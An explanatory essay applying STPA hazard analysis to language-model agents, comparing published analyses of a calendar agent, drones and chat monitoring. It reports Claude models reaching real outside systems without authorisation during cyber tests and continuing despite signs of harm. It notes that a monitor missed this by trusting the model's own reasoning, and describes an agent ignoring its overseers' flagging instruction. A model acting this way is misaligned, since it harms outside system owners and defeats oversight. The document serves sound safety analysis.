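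OpenAI's new monitor shows how such pressure arises. The company made the first version deliberately conservative, and has since adjusted it to try to interrupt users less often without weakening the safeguards. The aim is sensible and each adjustment may be harmless, but someone who compares each setting only with the previous one could miss a large change over a year. Comparing each setting with the original as well, and repeating the original tests, would be safer.

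Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, recommend regular audits and a formal procedure for managing changes. Both give the people in charge feedback about the safeguards, which they don't get from monitoring the agent.

The four FRAM patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues have not shown that they occur. FRAM requires observing how people work, and the researchers relied only on published descriptions. They also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology behaves consistently, because a language model's output varies so much. FRAM treats variation as the result of people and systems doing their best, so the patterns do not cover an agent that deliberately works against its safeguards.

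A company could test for drift with records it may already have. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the agent's activity the monitoring covers, how long an intervention takes after an alert, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They also suggest comparing the amount of agent-written code with the reviewers' capacity, and checking the quality of a sample of reviews. Because some of these figures could expose security weaknesses, they propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

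## How the hazard lists differ: one agent drawn three ways

No published study appears to draw one language-model agent in all three roles. Barrett and colleagues come closest, but they sketch several kinds of control loop and develop only the one in which people govern the AI. Rismani and colleagues draw their sepsis warning system as both an adviser and a controller, but that system is a simple statistical model, not an agent.

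The calendar agent of Doshi and colleagues is small enough to draw as a controller, an adviser and a governed process. The drawings below are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

To isolate the effect of the role, the losses and hazards have to stay the same. The losses are the user's privacy, other people's time and the user's ability to keep commitments. Three hazards can lead to them:

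- H1: Private details of an event reach someone who is not attending it.
- H2: Someone who is attending a meeting has the wrong time for it.
- H3: An event that the user needs to attend is missing from the calendar or has the wrong time.

None of these mentions the agent, a tool or a person who approves anything, so the same list works for every drawing.

### The commands in each drawing

If the agent is a controller, it has two commands, `update_event` and `send_email`. STPA has four types of unsafe control action, so the analyst considers 2 × 4 = 8 entries.

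If the agent is an adviser, it proposes a new time and drafts an email. The user then moves the event and sends the email. The list again has eight entries because the two commands are the same, but the user now issues them.

If the agent is a governed process, people instruct it, confirm its requests, set its permissions, change its model or prompt, and stop it. Five commands give 20 entries. Some of the entries for each drawing might read:

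| STPA type | Controller | Adviser | Governed process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not email Bob after moving a meeting that he attends (H2) | The user moves the meeting but does not send Bob the email that the agent drafted (H2) | The user does not tell the agent which of two clashing events must stay where it is (H3) |
| Given | The agent emails Bob details of an event that he does not attend (H1) | The user sends Bob a draft with details of an event that he does not attend (H1) | The developer adds an instruction to explain every change while the agent can read private events (H1) |
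| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent moves the meeting after Bob has set out for it (H2) | The user moves the meeting to the proposed time after another event has taken that slot (H3) | The user stops the agent after it has moved an event that had to stay (H3) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable | Not applicable | The administrator leaves the agent with access to private events after the task that required it (H1) |

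The controller and adviser entries look similar but have different causes. When the agent is the controller, it might fail to email Bob because the model treats the move as the end of the task, and a better prompt could help. When the agent is an adviser, the user might fail to email him because they assume the agent already has. A visible "not sent" label could help with that.

The totals of 8, 8 and 20 count boxes to fill in, not dangers. The last type does not apply to moving an event or sending an email, so the first two drawings have six usable boxes each. It does apply to permissions and to a stop that is only a pause, so the governed drawing has at least 17. One box can also hold several entries. For an email, the "given" box could cover sending it to the wrong recipient, revealing a private detail and stating an incorrect time.

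These counts treat `list_events` as a request for feedback, so if the agent moves a meeting without reading the calendar first, the omission appears as a cause in the fourth step of STPA. If the analyst treats the call as a command instead, the controller drawing has 12 entries. The adviser drawing also has 12, because the agent still reads the calendar to prepare its advice, which adds four entries to the user's eight. The governed drawing stays at 20 because no person issues the call. Treating the call as a command is safer in a real analysis, because the analyst then has to consider missing and late readings one by one.

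The length of a hazard list also depends on how finely the analyst divides the commands. The *STPA Handbook* suggests starting with broad commands, such as a climb, and later dividing them into more specific ones, such as pitch and thrust. If the analyst divides "confirm" into confirming a move and confirming an email, the list for the governed drawing grows from 20 entries to 24, although the agent has not changed.

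A single drawing with the agent's two commands and people's five would have 28 entries. The adviser drawing would add none, because the user's decision to send a draft is already counted as a confirmation.

### One disclosed appointment, three constraints

Inverting H1 gives a safety constraint that is the same in every drawing: private details of an event must not reach anyone who is not attending it. Analysts also invert each unsafe control action to get a constraint on the controller that owns it, and these constraints differ:

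| | Controller | Adviser | Governed process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | The agent emails Bob details of an appointment that he is not attending | The user sends Bob a draft with those details | The administrator lets the agent read private titles when its task requires only times |
| Possible cause | The title is in the context, and the model uses it to explain the change | The approval screen shows the new time but not the text of the email | The standard setting gives access to the whole calendar |
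| Constraint | The agent must not email details of an event to someone who is not attending it | The user must not send a draft that contains such details | The administrator must not give access to titles that the task does not require |
| Remedy | Software blocks the flow of data | A better approval screen | A narrower permission |

Blocking the data flow, as Doshi and colleagues propose, protects the user even if nobody is watching, as long as the labels on private data are correct.

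The adviser's constraint applies to a person, so the designer has to give that person a way to follow it. The approval screen should show the whole email, with a warning beside any detail from an event that the recipient is not attending. To avoid approval fatigue, Doshi and colleagues want to ask the user only when a decision could cause a loss. By that standard, the screen should warn about Bob's email but not about an ordinary change of time.

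A narrower permission keeps the information from the model. For example, `list_events` could show other events only as "busy". The conversation in the paper begins with a notice that contains the new appointment's title, so the notice would have to omit the title as well.

The narrower permission reduces H1 but makes H3 more likely, because an agent that sees only busy times cannot tell a medical appointment from a routine meeting and might move the wrong one. An analyst who wrote a separate hazard list for each role could overlook this trade-off.

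The original conversation does not fit any of the drawings exactly. The agent asks whether to move the meeting, and the user agrees but never sees the email. The agent is therefore an adviser on rescheduling the meeting and a controller of the email. An analyst who noticed only the question might draw the agent as an adviser and blame the leak on a careless user, even though the user had no chance to prevent it.

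All three remedies are also purely preventive. The *STPA Handbook* recommends constraints for what should happen after a hazard occurs. Carlucci and colleagues follow this advice in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, writing one constraint to prevent each of their eight hazards, one to detect and correct it, and one to recover from the losses. For the calendar agent, the constraint to detect and correct could require the system to tell the user at once what it disclosed and to whom. That constraint is the same in every drawing, but the analyst still has to decide who or what will carry it out.

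### An entry in one drawing is a cause in another

The three unsafe control actions can all occur in the same accident. The administrator gives the agent access to private titles, the agent puts one in a draft, and the user sends the draft to Bob.

In the governed drawing, the administrator's permission is the unsafe control action. In the controller drawing, the permission helps explain why the agent sent the email. In the adviser drawing, the permission and the agent's draft both help explain why the user sent the email. An analyst who keeps asking why can therefore start from any of these drawings and reach all three remedies.

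This works only if the analyst completes the fourth step and the diagram contains everyone involved. If the administrator is outside the boundary, the analyst can trace the leak to the agent's access but has no controller to assign the decision to.

The starting point matters even in a complete analysis. The analyst checks each command against all four types of unsafe control action, but finds a cause only by thinking of it. Someone who starts from the user's decision to send an email may well discover that the agent's access was too broad, but is less likely to ask whether the administrator might remove access too early, causing the agent to miss an important event.

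The role therefore affects what an analyst examines thoroughly more than what they could find in principle. When time is limited, this can determine which remedy gets built.

### What the published lists contain

The published analyses show a similar pattern. The remedies tend to apply to whoever owns the unsafe control actions, and the gaps tend to concern someone else:

| Analysis | Owner of the unsafe action | Typical cause | Typical remedy | What is absent |
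|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues | The agent | Private data passes between tools that are safe separately | Rules that software enforces on each call | Unsafe decisions by the people who write the rules |
| Walsh and colleagues | The drone, in the printed example | An attacker deceives a sensor or a model | Markers for friendly forces, training against deceptive patterns | Commands from people who train or update the models |
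| Tetteh and colleagues | The model, automatic checks and an engineer | Missing records, changed settings, unresolved errors | Logs, recorded versions, a gate that holds back reports | An engineer's approval of an analysis that omits a hazard |
| Charnetzki and Pomales | The user, by implication | Poor output goes unnoticed, or the user trusts the system too much or too little | Information about sources, checks on output, ways to override it | Specific decisions by the user |
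| Hong and colleagues | Data scientists | Too much trust in a new version, too much data to review | Automatic alerts, procedures, monthly check-ins | The assistant's own recommendations |
| Barrett and colleagues | The agent's overseers | Outdated beliefs about the agent, dependence on it | Audits, a formal procedure for changes | The agent's failure to raise an alert, as an unsafe control action |
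| Carlucci and colleagues | Mostly engineers and safety staff, sometimes the agent | Delay, misplaced trust, missing feedback | Minimal permissions, independent checks, faster oversight | The code reviewer's decisions |

The clearest comparison is between Walsh and colleagues' drones and Barrett and colleagues' chat-monitoring agent, because both analyses include a missed alert.

Walsh and colleagues list a drone's failure to report an unidentified person as an unsafe control action. In their diagram alerts travel up to the operator, so a strict analyst would call them feedback. But treating the alert as a command gave them a definite entry for which to find causes, and they describe three attacks that could lead to it:

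- Intruders disguise themselves as friendly forces. This fails because friendly forces carry markers that the system recognises.
- Intruders wear patterns that confuse the computer vision model. The defenders considered training and image processing to counter this, but only a practical test can show whether these would work.
- Intruders create ambiguous signals elsewhere. The drone leaves its route to investigate and misses the real threat. The defenders had no countermeasure, so this attack succeeds.

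Barrett and colleagues place the missed alert inside the controlled process, and most of the causes they give there concern how the agent responds to its overseers. In one scenario, the agent has learned in training to value privacy, so it does not flag chats when doing so would identify the people in them. In another, the overseers tell it always to flag a certain term, but it ignores the instruction because it recognises that the staff would be swamped with false alarms. The overseers then force it to comply, and the false alarms make a real threat easier to miss.

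A controller analysis could also include an agent that ignores instructions, and a governance analysis could include a disguised intruder. Each team's aim probably influenced its hazard list as much as the role it gave the agent. Walsh and colleagues wanted to find attacks, whereas Barrett and colleagues wanted to find ways people lose control of an AI.

### Do hazards depend on the role?

In theory, changing the agent's role should affect only the unsafe control actions and the loss scenarios. The *STPA Handbook* calls for hazards general enough to cover technical failures, design errors and human procedures. Walsh and colleagues write that hazards "don't depend on system implementation". But Barrett and colleagues write that the specific nature of the hazards depends on the control structure and the details of the design.

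Walsh and colleagues offer some evidence for their view from an exercise in which two teams analysed the same drones. The defenders knew the design, but the attackers knew only part of it, so they based their diagram, which contained no language model, on what any such system would have to do: plan a mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep the drone on its route, and recognise what to report.

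Both teams identified the same four losses but listed them in a different order. The defenders named seven hazards and the attackers six, and most matched. For example, the attackers' single hazard of a drone that cannot collect and report accurate data corresponded to two of the defenders' hazards, false detections and missed detections. The defenders overlooked one of the attackers' hazards, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

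This modestly supports the principle. The attackers could not have taken their hazards from the model's role, because their diagram did not give it one. But it was a single exercise, and it varied what the teams knew about the design, not the role they gave the same model. The missing hazard also shows that lists can differ for reasons unrelated to the role.

Barrett and colleagues have a point about sub-hazards, since analysts may tailor these to a design. Their paper contains both kinds of wording. Its main hazard, an unidentified bombing threat, would make sense even if the agency used no AI. But the "hazard" column in their table of scenarios includes "constraint on executing the right control action", which makes sense only if overseers have to give the right commands.

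Other published lists also have the role built into them. Each of the following could be reworded to fit any role:

| Published wording, shortened | Role it assumes | Wording that fits any role |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards do not match the model's abilities or autonomy (Carlucci and colleagues) | Governed process | Code that nobody authorised is running on the company's computers |
| The system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring (Hong and colleagues) | Governed process | The service recommends trails that are dangerous to use |
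| The user relies too much or too little on the system (Charnetzki and Pomales) | Adviser | The organisation is acting on false information about a competitor |
| A call to the model leaves no record (Tetteh and colleagues) | Controller | A safety report is in use, and nobody can trace its findings |

Charnetzki and Pomales call their entries "critical hazard scenarios" and may not have meant them as hazards in the strict sense. The wording still matters when someone inverts an entry to get a requirement. "The system lacks a dashboard" becomes "the system must have a dashboard", which prescribes a solution before anyone has considered alternatives. If the entry is instead "the service recommends dangerous trails", the requirement is that the service must not recommend them, and the designer could meet it by adding a dashboard, blocking certain trails or checking conditions before each answer.

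In some cases, the agent's assigned role affected the hazard list because of the order in which the analysts worked. Tetteh and colleagues report that they found hazards such as the unlogged call by going through the four types of unsafe control action. When analysts derive hazards from a controller's commands instead of writing the hazards first, the hazards naturally reflect who that controller is.

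### When control itself is the loss

A better defence of hazards that mention oversight is that losing control of an AI may itself be a harm, rather than only a dangerous state that may lead to harm. Barrett and colleagues describe a disagreement on this question. Carlucci and colleagues treat loss of control as a harm, since one of their six losses is the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

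If that is a loss, then a system that nobody can safely shut down is in a hazardous state even before it damages anything. Carlucci and colleagues list this as a hazard, which seems legitimate. The mismatch between safeguards and the model's abilities is harder to defend as a hazard, because it looks more like a reason why people might lose control. In either case, analysts introduce the idea that people govern the model when they define the losses, before drawing any diagram.

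The calendar agent shows why this limits the principle. Suppose the user also counts losing their say over how they spend the day as a loss. An obvious hazard would be that the calendar contains changes the user did not agree to. If the agent is an adviser, this happens only when something goes wrong, but if it is a controller, this happens whenever it works as intended.

According to the *STPA Handbook*, a hazard must be a condition to prevent, not one the system has to be in to do its job. For example, "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight could crash. By the same reasoning, unapproved changes cannot be a hazard for an agent whose purpose is to make changes without asking. The user would have to give up some automation or choose a narrower hazard, such as changes they cannot see and reverse.

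The principle therefore holds well for losses such as injury or a leak of private information, which are equally bad whoever made the decision. It holds less well when the loss is about who gets to decide, and the analyst should then state that the hazard list assumes a particular role.

### Why the published counts are not comparable

The studies differ in too many ways for their totals to show the effect of the agent's role. They cover different systems, with boundaries of very different sizes. They also differ in depth. Hong and colleagues work through one command from their diagram, while Carlucci and colleagues work through all seven of theirs but say that a full analysis would produce more unsafe control actions.

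The length of a list also depends on its purpose. Charnetzki and Pomales wrote for busy managers, whereas Hong and colleagues wanted to explore as widely as possible. The difference in length reflects the intended reader at least as much as the model's role.

Language models make the problem worse because they make it easy to produce more entries. Hong and colleagues' list grew by about seven losses per stakeholder and eight hazards per loss. At that rate, one more stakeholder would add about 58 hazards before anyone merged the duplicates. Carlucci and colleagues used a model for loss scenarios instead, so it affected a different step of their analysis.

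Yining Hong and Christian Kästner worked on the analyses of both the trail assistant and the calendar agent, yet the two lists are very different. The first analysis led to better monitoring, and the second to rules for tool calls. This fits the idea that the model's role influences the remedy, but the system and the paper's aim also changed.

A fairer test would give several teams the same description of an agent, with the same boundary, losses and hazards. Each team would draw the agent in an assigned role and complete all four steps, with the same time and the same rules on using language models. Each role would need several teams, because teams can disagree even when they use the same drawing. Researchers could compare the lists after the third step and after the fourth. If the lists differed after the third step but largely agreed after the fourth, the choice of role would matter mainly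 for analyses that stop early. If they still differed after the fourth, analysts would have a strong reason to draw every role that applies.

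## Checking what a finished analysis has missed

A reviewer usually receives an analysis that somebody else drew, often with the model in a single role. Checking its entries is fairly easy, but it is harder to find the commands, people and assumptions that the first team never wrote down.

### Five places to look

The reviewer can work through the diagram before reading any of the tables:

1. Write a job title beside every command, and beside every rule that software enforces. If nobody writes the rules for a list of permitted commands, the diagram lacks a controller. Look for one-way powers too: if someone can give the agent more access, someone should be able to take it away.
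2. For each controller, ask what it has to know before it gives each command, and find the feedback that would tell it. The feedback may not exist, may arrive too late, or may come only from the model that the controller is supposed to check.
3. Apply the three tests for the model's role to every arrow that touches the model. If the analysis covers only one role, take the most important command from a missing role and write its four entries. This takes minutes and gives some idea of whether a full second drawing is worth the effort.
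4. At every arrow that ends at a language model, ask who can write the text that travels along it. The question catches prompt injection, but also text that one model writes and another reads, such as reasoning that goes to a monitor.
5. For every approval, suppose that the person approves everything, and see which hazards could then occur. Ask what evidence there is that the person does better than that.

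Careless approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an accident, whether or not they could have prevented it. In 2018 an automated Uber car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Kroll and colleagues add that people who only back up a machine tend to become complacent and lose track of the situation. An analysis creates the same arrangement if it answers a hazard with "the user reviews the output" but gives the user neither the time nor the information to do so.

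Each finding needs a status as well as a description. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues judge whether the evidence supports each requirement, contradicts it, or cannot settle it. Where the evidence cannot settle a requirement, they make a specific request for information. A reviewer inside a company can send that request to a particular person with a deadline for the answer.

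It also helps to check what the team discarded. Carlucci and colleagues report dropping two patterns from their study of drift, one of them because the safeguards they had assumed made it unrealistic. That is a fair reason to keep a list short, but a danger ruled out because of a safeguard becomes realistic again if the safeguard fails. If the team keeps its discarded entries on file, someone can reopen them.

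These checks do little good if the reviewer has no standing. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or the rest of the team took it for a formality. They argue that a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Even then, the reviewer starts from the first team's diagram and may miss what it leaves out. A second team that draws its own diagram is less likely to miss the same things.

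### Two teams and one drone swarm

Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, tried this in the drone wargame that the missed alert discussed earlier came from. The defenders used STPA-SEC to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures, and the attackers used a modified form of it to plan attacks and get around the defences.

STPA-SEC follows the steps of STPA, but in the last one the analyst looks for attacks as well as accidental causes. Walsh and colleagues justify this by arguing that accidents and attacks involve the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one repair may prevent both.

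In the defenders' diagram, the language-model agent sits between one operator and a tool server, which passes mission commands to the surveillance and flight software. That software steers each drone through its flight control system, and a computer vision model reports what the cameras detect.

The teams worked through parallel steps with different aims:

| Step | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
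| Losses and hazards | List those to prevent | Choose those to bring about |
| Control structure | Draw the actual system | Sketch what any such system would have to do |
| Unsafe control actions | Work from the full design | Work from partial knowledge |
| Attacks | Prefer countermeasures that cover many attacks | Prefer attacks that would work on many designs, and note what they still need to find out |

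All five responsibilities in the attackers' sketch turned out to exist in the real design. The four losses the teams shared were death or injury, damage to equipment, failure to defend the base, and a leak of sensitive information. The defenders listed death or injury first and the leak last, whereas the attackers listed the leak first.

The defenders may have missed the hazard "Drone becomes uncontrollable" because the operator's only command in their diagram is to specify intent, with no separate command to stop or recall a drone. Someone who asked how the operator would stop a drone, and what would happen if it did not respond, would have come close to identifying the hazard. The omission may have had another cause, but these questions take little time to ask.

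The attackers proposed 21 attacks:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Was the attack relevant to the system? | 20 | 1 |
| Had the defenders anticipated it? | 10 | 11 |
| Did it succeed at least partly? | 10 | 11 |

The two groups of ten may not contain the same attacks, so the totals do not show that the defenders were beaten mainly by attacks they had overlooked. "Succeed" also seems to mean that an attack would get past the planned countermeasures on paper, and at least one outcome still depended on a practical test.

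Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-SEC enables defenders to anticipate attacks, and the defenders in their exercise did anticipate 10 of the 21. But no other team defended the same drones with a different method, so we can't tell from the exercise whether STPA-SEC helped more than an ordinary security review would have. The exercise is better evidence that a team can follow the method, know the design in full, and still miss about half of the attacks that a less informed team comes up with.

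The defenders had found 10 of the 21 attacks on the attackers' list, or 48%, but they may have found a different share of all possible attacks because the list is not a random sample. Obvious attacks tend to reach both lists, which makes the defenders' coverage look better than it is, while attackers who are trying to evade the defences make it look worse. Even a random sample of 21 would leave a range of roughly 28% to 68%. Narrowing this range would require more pairs of teams and more systems.

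Only two of the 20 attacks that Walsh and colleagues name target the language model. The rest target things like sensors, navigation, radio links, computer vision and the operator's attention. Earlier SEI research had criticised red teams, who test a system by attacking it, for concentrating on the generative model and neglecting real harm. Here the method seems to have helped the attackers avoid that mistake. A reviewer can do the same count on any finished analysis of an agent. If nearly every scenario begins with a mistake by the model, the team probably hasn't examined the rest of the diagram closely.

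### A test environment that was not sealed

Real incidents provide another, weaker check, because the reviewer already knows what went wrong. What follows shows where a known cause would fit in each drawing, but it does not show that an analyst would have found the cause in time.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testing company Irregular had built the tests, in which a model has to find hidden information on a fictional target's machine. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and no person intervened between actions.

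The models' reasoning mostly mistook the systems they reached for part of the exercise, and the operators wrongly thought the environment was sealed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about the open connection, which came from a misunderstanding between them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds another false assumption, that the invented name of one target did not belong to anyone real.

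Each role would have led an analyst towards a different belief:

| Role of the model | Unsafe control action | Mistaken belief among its causes |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The model attacks a machine whose owner has not agreed to the test | The model's |
| Governed process | Staff start a run while the environment has an open internet connection | The operators' |
| Adviser | The company releases a model with too few safeguards | Neither |

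Drawing the model as an adviser has some justification. Anthropic runs these tests to learn what a model can do and to design safeguards before release, so the results are feedback for a decision that people make. An analyst with that purpose in mind would ask whether the test might underestimate the model's abilities, but would not consider harm done during the test itself.

Drawing the model as a controller can lead the analyst to both beliefs. Under Thomas's rule for conflicting signals, the model made a wrong decision, and the analyst then asks where the false information came from. Here it came from the prompt, and so from the people who thought the environment was sealed. But the analyst can trace it to those people only if they are inside the boundary.

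An analyst who accepted that the environment was sealed could also have missed both beliefs in any of the drawings. Anthropic acknowledged in July that a test with only fictional targets may look low-risk because nothing inside it is real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. STPA's rule against this is to keep an entry on the list even when a safeguard should prevent it. In this case, following that rule would have mattered as much as choosing the right role.

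### What the models believed

The word "belief" caused trouble in the investigation itself. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, on the grounds that the models believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that account in September and now attributes the models' behaviour to reasoning biased towards whatever let them continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

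The evidence is most detailed for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its tool calls, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the session with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but did not significantly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live outside system reliably stopped it from continuing by the same route.

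The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model eventually realised that its target was real and stopped. A single entry reading "the model believes it is in a simulation" would fit only some of these cases.

This supports the *STPA Handbook*'s rule that the context of an unsafe control action should describe actual conditions. "The model attacks a machine whose owner has not agreed to the test" was true in every incident and remained true when Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. The distinction also matters for remedies, because an analyst who accepted the July account might have proposed only giving the models more accurate information, which the replays suggest would often not have been enough.

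One of Anthropic's new requirements is that testers write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". In a control structure, the instruction is a command that still applies when the environment changes, whereas the claim is feedback about the environment and becomes false if someone makes a configuration error.

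Instructions can become less effective as the context grows. In replays of the Mythos 5 session, a reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A reviewer should therefore not accept an instruction in the prompt as the only control on a long session.

The incidents are also relevant to the checks for feedback and text channels. Anthropic now requires testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, which gives operators feedback they had lacked. Monitoring the runs was harder. According to Irregular, such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and ordinary monitors flag legitimate activity in these tests because the tests consist of attacks.

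Anthropic later ran one of its own monitors over the Mythos 5 session. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The controller (the monitor) had relied on feedback written by the controlled process (the model), not planted by an outsider. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model's reasoning had not described it. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would be safer than choosing one version.

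In a separate review of its model training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. Adding a person to the diagram would not have fixed this without also measuring how often that person is right.

All of this comes from companies describing their own failures. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, whose findings could change the account again.

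### An analysis is valid only inside its frame

The assumption that the test environment was sealed illustrates a more general criticism. Kroll and colleagues consider STAMP, the accident theory behind STPA, a promising way to study AI systems, but they argue that any such model represents a system only partially and that an analysis is valid only within the frame it draws. Inside it, the analyst uses stand-ins for the things that matter. Kroll and colleagues also ask whether translating social and ethical harms into the language of safety engineering leaves out much of what activists and policymakers care about.

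They think better work increases the danger, because people are more likely to take a passed analysis for a safe system when the analysis is detailed within its frame. Carlucci and colleagues call their results exploratory, but their long tables could easily have this effect on a busy manager. STPA has no pass mark, but an organisation creates one when it makes a completed analysis a condition for launch.

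Kroll and colleagues see the same risk in documentation generally. Documentation helps when people use it to work through decisions, but otherwise it can become a ritual that gives an impression of control, as with an STPA report that nobody opens after launch.

Some accident researchers argue that each control added after an analysis makes a system more complex and so creates new ways for it to fail. Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson that a control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Redesigning the system so that the hazard cannot occur is better still, and can reduce both risk and complexity. Withholding private titles from the calendar agent is closer to this ideal than adding software to inspect every email.

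The best reply to the criticism about frames is that every safety judgement has one, and an STPA analysis at least records it. Carlucci and colleagues argue that these methods are meant to make the analyst's judgements auditable, not to remove them, and they present their own results as one defensible application. Because they published the diagram and a list of assumed safeguards, an outsider can notice gaps such as the missing code reviewer. Such an omission would be much harder to find if they had reported only a single benchmark score.

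The reply is partly right, but it depends on someone being able and willing to dispute the frame. Readers of a diagram notice a wrong arrow more easily than a missing one. The drone team's missing hazard was found because other people had drawn the same system for a different purpose. A company gets little of this benefit if it keeps its diagram private, or if it publishes the diagram and ignores the objections.

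A frame can also go out of date. Irregular points out that people constantly register new website names, so a name that was fictional when engineers designed a test may later belong to a real organisation. It now plans to recheck its tests before each run. An STPA report on an agent needs a similar provision. Its first page could state the boundary, the assumed safeguards, the roles that the team left out, and the version of the model and its tools. It could also list the changes that would require a new analysis, such as a new tool, a different approval setting or a connection to the internet.
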